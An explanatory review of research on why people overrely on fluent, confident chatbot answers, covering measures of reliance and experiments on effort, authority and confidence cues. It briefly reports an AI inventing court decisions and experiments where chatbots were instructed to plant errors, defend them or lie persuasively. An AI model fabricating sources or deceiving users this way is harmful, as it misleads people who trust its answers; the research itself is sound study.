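# Fluent and confident wording in language model answers as a cause of overreliance

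## What overreliance on a chatbot's answer means and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They answer almost any question in prose that tends to be grammatical, well organised and polished whether or not its content is true. People often accept the false content along with the rest. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin (2026) mention in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system.

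Overreliance usually means accepting an answer that is wrong. Many researchers suspect that polished wording is part of the cause. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, for example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that the fluent, authoritative style of a chatbot's single answer can make people scrutinize it less and stick with the first thing they read. Testing this requires a definition of overreliance and a way to measure it, and researchers use several of each.

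### Accepting, rejecting and trusting

Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer. Both terms come from research on decision aids, which are systems that give a person an alert, a recommendation or a diagnosis but leave the decision to them. The same research uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a decision aid instead of searching for information oneself. Automation bias is one possible cause of overreliance, but people can overrely without it. For example, a doctor might look everything up, weigh it badly and accept the aid's wrong diagnosis.

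Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is something a person does. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a student with ten minutes left may paste in a chatbot's answer she doesn't trust.

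Trust and reliance are connected. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 patients each, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, and asked them after every case how much they trusted it on a scale from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Even when their trust was high, they rejected about three in four wrong diagnoses, so a questionnaire about trust could not have replaced counting how often they accepted wrong advice.

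Researchers don't agree on how to define overreliance. One of the science questions that Srinivasan and Thomason gave laypeople asked how many basic units of information in DNA are needed to encode a single amino acid. The right answer is three, and the wrong option was four. Suppose a chatbot answers "four" to someone who already believed it was four. That person has accepted a wrong answer, which is overreliance as Liu and colleagues define it. Under the narrower definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), the person would overrely only by changing their answer from "three" to "four", because when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the broad definition and ten that used the narrower approach, which requires people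 to answer before they see the advice.

The broad definition, which includes cases where the person already believed the chatbot's wrong answer, suits chatbots better because people usually ask before they have settled on an answer of their own. But some of the errors it counts would have happened without the chatbot, so an experiment needs a comparison group that answers without it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each answer turned out to be right. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and a person has no way to spot the five errors, her best policy is to accept every answer, yet she would be counted as overrelying five times. They therefore define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and call it overreliance only when that level is higher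 than a rational person's would be with the same information. This is a fairer standard for blaming people, but it is much harder to apply because the researcher has to work out what a rational person would have done, and counting accepted errors remains common.

### The conclusion and its presentation

A chatbot's answer has a conclusion, which is right or wrong, and a presentation, which is how the answer conveys that conclusion. The presentation includes the answer's length, the readability of its words and sentences, its linguistic fluency (how polished the text is), and its conversational delivery (the chatty tone and the back-and-forth). It also includes any hedge, which is wording that marks the answer as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, but", and any explanation, which is the reasons the answer gives. Those reasons may not be how the model reached its conclusion. The ease a reader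 feels is not part of the presentation, because it is a property of the reader.

Here is the wrong answer to the DNA question in four invented styles:

| Style | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Four. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I think it's four. |
| Explained | Four. DNA has four kinds of base and has to specify twenty amino acids. Groups of four bases give 256 combinations, which is more than enough for all twenty. |
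| Conversational | Great question! It's four. Think of each amino acid as having its own four-letter word in the DNA. Want to see how the cell reads them? |

The explained version gives a false answer in its first word, but everything after that is true. Groups of three bases give 64 combinations, which is also enough, and cells use groups of three. A reader who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and may well be more convinced of the false answer. The explained version is also longer than the plain one and has no hedge, so an experiment comparing it with the hedged version would change several things at once and couldn't show which of them mattered.

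The way an answer is presented can still help people judge whether it is right. If a chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong, the hedge is useful evidence and people should respond to it. A link to a source can help too, because it reduces the time and effort needed to check the answer. Wording that only sounds sourced doesn't make checking easier. Biswas and Lin searched 368,644 answers from real conversations and detected language that appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of them, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. Correcting for the detector's mistakes lowers the ratio from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

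### Counting what people accept

The most direct measure is agreement with wrong answers:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

Studies that use the same labels for their measures can calculate them with different denominators. Srinivasan and Thomason look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and divide by the number of those in which the AI was wrong. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides by all the cases of disagreement, including those where the AI was right. If a person disagrees with the AI 20 times, the AI is wrong in 5 of those cases, and she switches to the wrong answer in 3 of them, her overreliance is 60% by the first formula and 15% by the second. This difference alone often makes percentages from different experiments impossible to compare.

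Final accuracy, the share of decisions that end up right, is the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis (16 of the 22 studies report it). It can give a misleading picture of how wording affects reliance. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. People accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones when the wording is plain, and 88% and 65% when it is polished. If rejecting a wrong answer leads to the right one, and rejecting a right answer leads to a wrong one, final accuracy falls only from 68% to 66.8%, although acceptance of wrong answers rises from 50% to 65%.

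| Invented example, per 100 answers | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 48 | 52.8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 20 | 26 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 40) | 20 | 14 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 66.8 |

Final accuracy is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected, and Schoeffer and colleagues build their framework on this sum. When answers are polished, users accept 4.8 more right answers but reject 6 fewer wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 68 to 66.8.

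If the chatbot is instead right 80 times in 100 and people behave as before, plain wording leads to 74 correct decisions (64 right answers accepted and 10 wrong ones rejected). Polished wording leads to 77.4 (70.4 accepted and 7 rejected), so it now looks like an improvement. At these acceptance rates, polished wording produces more correct decisions whenever the chatbot is right more than about 65% of the time. The gain comes from people accepting more answers from a chatbot that is right more often, without getting any better at spotting errors. Schoeffer and colleagues warn more generally that a change to a system can raise decision quality just by making people go along with it more.

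The assumption about rejections holds when there are only two options. With an open question, someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose a different wrong answer, and then rejecting is worth less than the table suggests.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A person either accepts an answer or doesn't, so many experiments instead ask people to rate how confident they are that an answer is right, for example from 0 to 100%. Researchers can check these ratings in two ways, and Steyvers and colleagues use both in their calibration study of language model answers.

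Calibration is the match between how confident people are in answers and how often the answers are right. If people give an average rating of 80% to answers that are right 60% of the time, they are overconfident by 20 points. An average can hide errors that cancel out, so a finer version sorts the answers into bins by rating and compares confidence with accuracy in each one:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

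Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of answers altogether. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual statistic is AUC, short for area under the curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the chance that the person gave the right one the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

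AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

where c is the rating. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect separation gives 1.

People can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 60% of the time and rates every answer at 60% is perfectly calibrated, but her AUC is 0.5, so her ratings don't help her decide which answers to check. Someone who rates every right answer at 95% and every wrong one at 90% has an AUC of 1 but is far too confident in the wrong ones. I think discrimination is the more telling measure of how fluent, confident wording affects people, because a style that raises confidence in every answer equally could look like an improvement in calibration if people had started out too doubtful.

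In the 100-answer example, treating "accept" as a high rating and "reject" as a low one gives an AUC of 0.65 for plain wording and 0.615 for polished wording. Part of that small drop comes from having only two ratings. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its measure d′, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers after converting each to a position on a normal curve, is 0.84 for plain wording and 0.79 for polished. Readers in the example tell right answers from wrong ones about as well with polished wording as with plain, or slightly worse, and they accept polished answers more readily.

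Guo and colleagues also separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right occasions, and they measure both by what people earn from their decisions. They calculate three payoffs: R for an ideal person who makes the best use of the information available, R^m for an ideal person who must follow the AI as often as the real participants did, and B for the participants themselves. R − R^m is the loss from following too often or too seldom. R^m − B is the loss from following on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss. To make experiments comparable, they divide both losses by the largest gain in payoff that combining human and AI could give over the better of the two alone.

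### How far advice moves an estimate

When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives an example in which a person guesses that a flight covers 400 km, is advised that it covers 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The person moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 50/100 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. A few people move past the advice, and researchers commonly set those values to 1. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so researchers exclude the case.

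According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, studies typically report a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, so people usually favour their own judgement. The mean can hide differences between people, since it would also be 0.3 if three people in ten adopted the advice fully and seven ignored it. The weight also doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and a high weight counts as overreliance only where the advice was wrong.

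### What people do with the answer

Researchers can use logs of behaviour to study how people arrive at a decision. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' replies to chatbots into accepting, checking ("What is your source?") and challenging (disputing the answer). Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of the exchanges where they replied to a checkable claim. The other 71.3% can't serve as a rate of overreliance, because nobody established which answers were true, and a user who looked the claim up elsewhere and was satisfied counts as accepting.

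Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by planting errors in a chatbot's answers. They had 77 people, mostly of university age, do three kinds of task with a chatbot built on GPT-4: rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word science article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details, and to defend them if anyone objected. For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that appeared in the participant's work. For the ranking, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

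A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that were associated with high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns. In the trip task, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer errors did so one to three times a minute and tended to edit what they had pasted. Careful participants read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people who overrelied more went back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its answer once and then ranked the items on their own. In the summary task, people who overrelied more moved large blocks of text, while the others corrected individual words. In the last pattern, nine people paused,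 apparently doubting the ranking, but gave in after taking their doubts to the chatbot, which one of them said "convinced me".

These are correlations from a fairly small study, and some of the patterns rest on a handful of people. Each stretch of recording is labelled with the participant's score for the whole task, so a careful minute by someone who ended up with many errors counts as a heavy relier's behaviour. The 15-minute limits and the instruction to use the chatbot probably encouraged copying. Above all, every participant got the same kind of fluent text, so the logs can't show whether the heavy reliers would have copied less from plainer text.

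## Why people might accept polished answers to save effort

Psychologists sometimes call people "cognitive misers" because they avoid hard thinking when something easier will do. In research on automation bias, this idea helps explain why someone might follow an alert without checking the evidence behind it. Chatbots save even more effort, since a person can paste in a question and copy out the answer in seconds. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found that the time college students spent on maths word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by about 27% relative to graph problems, which aren't, in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

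In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose, often without being aware of it, between doing a task themselves, checking the AI's answer and simply accepting it. They pick whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. For example, people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a bad reply could do real harm. The researchers therefore reject the view that overreliance is an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

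### When checking is worth its cost

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the trade-off in words, but a short formula captures it. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the answer is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c the checking cost, with L and c in the same units (dollars, say, or minutes of work). Someone who accepts the answer unchecked loses p × L on average. Someone who checks pays c for certain and avoids the loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

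p × L > c

Suppose a person thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2), accepting a wrong answer would lose her 5 units (L = 5), and the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.8 units (c = 0.8). Her expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked is 1, which is more than 0.8, so she checks. If she thinks the chance of an error is only 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and she accepts the answer. She checks only when p is above c / L, which is 0.16 here.

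Because p is a belief, it can be far from the truth. If the chatbot is wrong 40% of the time but she believes it is wrong 10% of the time, she will accept many wrong answers while acting sensibly on that belief.

The formula assumes that a check always finds the error and that correcting it takes no effort. In the mathematical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a light check catches obvious errors, deeper checks require more work, such as redoing a calculation or asking an expert, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. If a check finds an error with probability d, and redoing the task takes effort r, the rule becomes p × d × (L − r) > c. With d = 0.9 and r = 1, the left side for the person in the first example is 0.72, which is less than 0.8, so they no longer check.

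### How polish could change the decision

Suppose a person checks an answer only when the expected loss from accepting it outweighs the effort of checking. The loss from a wrong answer depends on what the person needs it for, so polish can affect the decision only by making an error seem less likely or by changing the effort of checking.

Polish could make an answer easier or harder to check. Good organisation helps the reader find the claim that matters. But a spelling mistake or garbled sentence can quickly warn the reader that an answer may be wrong, and if a wrong answer has neither, the reader has to look something up to find the error.

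The wish to save effort doesn't explain why a polished answer would seem more likely to be right, because it is just as much a reason to accept a bare "Four." as a polished paragraph ending in "four". In text by human authors, polish may be some evidence of accuracy, since people who take care over their sentences often take care over their facts. It's much weaker evidence in a chatbot's text, which is polished whether or not it's accurate. The effort account has to be combined with another to explain why readers might still treat polish as strong evidence. For example, they might defer to text that sounds expert or take ease of reading as a sign of truth.

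If people accept polished answers to save effort, they should check long answers less, because those contain more to verify. However, an answer with twice as many claims also has nearly twice as many chances to be wrong, and a reader who realised this would expect more errors as well as more work. The account also predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance only where they make checking easier. Checking the arithmetic in the explained answer to the DNA question won't expose the error, so that explanation shouldn't reduce overreliance.

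Payment for accuracy raises L, and a quick way of checking lowers c, so both should shrink any effect of style. Suppose that c = 0.8 and that polish lowers p from 0.2 to 0.1:

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Plain wording (p = 0.2) | Polished wording (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6, accept | 0.3, accept |
| 5 | 1.0, check | 0.5, accept |
| 10 | 2.0, check | 1.0, check |

Style makes a difference only when L is between 4 and 8. Raising L from 5 to 10 removes the effect, as does lowering c to 0.4 while L stays at 5. But raising L from 3 to 5 creates an effect. An experiment with a small bonus could therefore find that payment made style matter more, without refuting the account.

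### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online participants. For each maze, participants had to choose the right exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

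When the suggested route wasn't shown, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). This fits the idea that people accept answers to save effort, because medium mazes take longer to check. Highlighting the route on the maze made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones (50 by 50), where tracing a coloured line is much quicker than searching for the exit. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't reduce overreliance at any size. In a small follow-up with hard mazes, the line changed colour where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

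To measure how much people valued the explanations, the researchers offered 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and fewer credits for solving one with the route as well. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. They also gave up about 17 more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones.

In the payment experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. The highlighted route had more than twice as large an effect on the scale of the researchers' statistical models. Forcing people to think, for instance by making them wait for the AI's explanation, reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment but also led them to reject more correct advice.

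These results are good evidence that the effort of checking affects what people accept, but weaker evidence about polish. The AI gave strings of directions rather than the prose a chatbot writes, and the researchers deliberately kept it impersonal so that trust wouldn't affect the results. Every wrong route also contained a visible error, while a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may contain none.

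### Puzzles and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, doubt that saving effort fully explains why people accept polished answers. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and contrast this with strategic uses of a tool, such as doing a sum on a calculator. They think people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, and so feel less of the doubt that would normally make them stop and think.

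In one laboratory study, 359 people solved seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the participants, 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale. Participants who could consult it did so on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

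When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles and followed it on 79.8% of those, which is about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong. Some of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, since people without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when the chatbot was right. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

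Time pressure can test whether people accept answers to save effort, because it makes checking harder. In Shaw and Nave's second study, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle didn't make people follow wrong answers more often (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), but it did make them worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. Across the pooled studies, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people without it. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, which may account for part of the drop.

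People who enjoy thinking hard should mind the effort of checking less, but the evidence on them is mixed too. In the first study, they consulted the chatbot less often, but when they did, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers, although they were in the pooled data. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor of following wrong answers, which suggests that p matters at least as much as c.

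The third study, with 450 people, combined payment with feedback. For each right answer, half the participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery. They also found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). So they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious.

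This fits the checking rule, but we can't tell from the design which part of the rule was responsible. Payment raises L, while feedback teaches people that the chatbot is often wrong, which raises p. Participants still accepted about 58% of the wrong answers, which may have been reasonable for some of them. If the chatbot was wrong half the time, checking an answer was worth about 10 cents (0.5 × 20) plus whatever the lottery ticket was worth. People in the maze experiments typically earned 20 cents a minute, and at that rate a minute spent on a puzzle would cost more than 10 cents.

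### Saying "I don't know"

When people can decline to answer, declining takes even less effort than copying the chatbot. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that a fairly small model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

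In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the model declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In three further experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions people declined to answer, with the percentage they answered correctly in brackets.

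| Experiment | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17 (28) | 21 (33) | 1 (10) | 2 (17) |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment | 32 (28) | 41 (27) | 2 (11) | 8 (16) |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | 35 (27) | 39 (27) | 1 (7) | 7 (14) |

Payment made people more careful. When participants had to ask for advice, paid participants asked for it on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for unpaid participants. When the advice appeared automatically, paid participants answered correctly twice as often as unpaid participants who saw the same advice. But payment restored only a small part of the willingness to decline. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no such interaction.

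A right answer earned as much as a wrong answer lost, so answering made financial sense only for someone who thought the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment with advice on request and reminders, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average (16% right, 8% declined, 76% wrong), while people without it lost about half a cent. Leaving the answer blank would have cost nothing and taken less effort than asking the model and typing out its answer, so a wish to save effort can't explain why people answered instead.

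Participants' beliefs can explain why they accepted the AI's answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were on average 73.5% confident in their answers, compared with 37.7% for those without it. At 73.5% confidence, a participant would expect to gain almost 5 cents by answering, and finding the film to check would take far more time than that is worth. Participants acted sensibly on their beliefs, but they seriously underestimated the chance that the answer was wrong.

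The experiment doesn't show that polish caused the mistake, because everyone with AI saw the same kind of text. Participants may instead have assumed that this model was as reliable as the chatbots they normally use. In the researchers' own tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

Incentives may have had a larger effect in Shaw and Nave's third study because the feedback corrected people's beliefs about the chatbot as well as giving them a reason to care. The type of question may matter too, since people can check the answer to a puzzle by thinking about it for a minute but can't work out the colour of a uniform in a film they don't remember.

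## Why people might defer to answers that sound expert

A polished answer might seem right to readers because it sounds like an expert's. Most people accept what a pharmacist tells them about a medicine without checking it, which is usually sensible. If a chatbot's answer sounds like a pharmacist's, people may accept it for the same reason.

### Machines as authorities

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people can treat a decision aid as an authority and follow it even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, as if flying an aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.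 The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six, and 23% followed all six.

Overrating the aid can't explain why the students followed it, because they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. But the joystick needed constant attention, so some of them may never have looked at the gauges. Skitka distinguishes people who don't look for other evidence from people who notice it but give it less weight than the aid. Only the second group is deferring to the aid, and we can't tell from the button presses which group a student was in.

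People may also defer to an authority because it takes some of the responsibility off them. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken users' sense of responsibility for a decision, and that the problem gets worse when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.

People might also see a computer as authoritative because they assume it has no opinions or interests of its own. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this assumption the machine heuristic. In an experiment by Sundar and Nass, people rated identical news stories as better when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the effect. If he is right, a chatbot that opens with "Great question!" seems less authoritative than one that sounds more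 like a machine.

The evidence for the machine heuristic is mixed. In *Man vs. Machine?*, Tandoc, Lim and Wu attributed news articles to an algorithm, a human or both in an experiment with 420 people in Singapore. They found no overall difference in how credible participants thought the three kinds of author were. If a chatbot's answers have authority, most of it may not come from the label "AI".

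### Why people read confidence as knowledge

People also judge expertise by how a speaker talks. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one fairly well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had more often been right about whether a stock would rise. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic.

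Laziness doesn't seem to explain the preference, since the third experiment suggested that it was stronger among people who enjoy thinking hard.

Reading confidence as knowledge is reasonable if the speaker sounds surer when she is more likely to be right. Let a be the share of her answers that are right, s the chance that she sounds confident when she is right, and t the chance that she sounds confident when she is wrong. Then

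P(right | confident) = a × s / (a × s + (1 − a) × t)

Suppose a human adviser and a chatbot are both right 70% of the time. The adviser sounds confident in 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. The chatbot sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones.

| Invented example | Confident answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 86% | 40% |
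| Chatbot | 70% | 70% |

The adviser's tone is useful evidence of accuracy, but the chatbot's is not. Someone who reads the chatbot's confidence as she would read the adviser's will expect 14% of its confident answers to be wrong, when 30% are. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 16%, so this mistake can lead her to skip a worthwhile check.

Listeners who trust a confident human speaker too much can correct this by finding out how often the speaker's confidence is justified. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake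 about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. They concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then judge the speaker by that match. Chatbot users rarely learn this, because they would have to check many of the chatbot's answers to find out how often it is confidently wrong.

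### What the authority account predicts

If readers treat an answer as a message from an expert, a hedge should lower reliance because the expert is reporting how much she knows. The effect should therefore depend on whose doubt the hedge expresses. "I'm not sure, but I think it's four" can only mean that the speaker doubts the answer. "There is some uncertainty about the number" could be an expert's description of an unsettled field, and a reader might trust her more for knowing that. Experiments that vary the wording of hedges can test whether first-person hedges lower reliance more than impersonal ones.

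If people defer to answers that sound expert, length and technical detail should increase their reliance, even when they make the answer harder to read. Here is an invented technical version of the wrong answer to the DNA question: "Four. The 256 possible tetranucleotides are sufficient to specify all twenty proteinogenic amino acids." A reader who doesn't know what a tetranucleotide is may assume that the author does. If people instead believe what they find easy to read, this version should convince them less than "Four".

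Polished wording should sway people less once they notice an error or learn that the source has a bad record. The witness experiments suggest that an exposed error will reduce trust in a chatbot more if it gave the answer confidently than if it hedged.

On the effort account, payment should reduce overreliance wherever checking is possible. On the authority account, people who believe they are talking to an expert and badly want to be right have a reason to follow the expert, so payment would help only if something also made the chatbot seem less expert. The puzzle and film experiments fit the authority account, since payment helped much more when it came with feedback, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

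### Trusting the statement more than the source

Anderl and colleagues report that people rate chatbots as less trustworthy than encyclopedias but may believe a chatbot's particular statements more. This is hard to explain if belief comes from the standing of the source, because people should then believe the encyclopedia's statements more.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar split. They showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts, two true and two false. One false text promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw all four texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum. The researchers matched the texts for length, structure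 and content, and participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The ChatGPT format raised the credibility of the false texts, so participants were worse at telling true from false. On average they still doubted the false texts, rating them below the midpoint of the scale. Format made no reliable difference to ratings of the true texts, and the ChatGPT format didn't reliably raise credibility overall.

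A general belief that machines are objective would have raised the ratings of true texts as well as false ones. It also can't explain why people found the false texts most credible on a forum, where strangers post whatever they like. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that a conversational style can make a source seem competent. But their forum posts also carried a username that hinted at health expertise, which could have had the same effect on its own. The study used only two false texts, so the result may also depend on their particular claims.

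The authority account could still hold if readers' opinion of chatbots in general is separate from their impression of whoever seems to be speaking in a particular passage. A questionnaire about chatbots measures the general opinion, but someone reading a clear, specific paragraph about blood pressure may judge its author as they would any stranger who talked that way. The encyclopedia's reputation would then matter little once people were reading the text. This version of the account is harder to refute, because almost any feature of a text that raises belief could count as a sign of expertise. Testing its predictions about hedges and difficult vocabulary is therefore more useful than comparing sources.

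### What happens when the adviser is always wrong

People should stop trusting an adviser that is repeatedly wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI, which was told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie.

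In the first four conversations the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer in that last conversation.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
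| Participant unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, even after four wrong answers in a row. The third experiment is the clearest evidence of overreliance, because the adviser's last answer was always wrong and participants had been 95% confident in the right one. It also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

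In the first experiment, 61% of participants switched to the adviser's answer, which is surprising because they had just seen the adviser fail four times. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Participants who had spotted the pattern should have kept their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The difference between 40% and 61% suggests that a persuasive argument can partly make up for a terrible record. Participants rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so this is another case of people relying on a source they say they don't trust.

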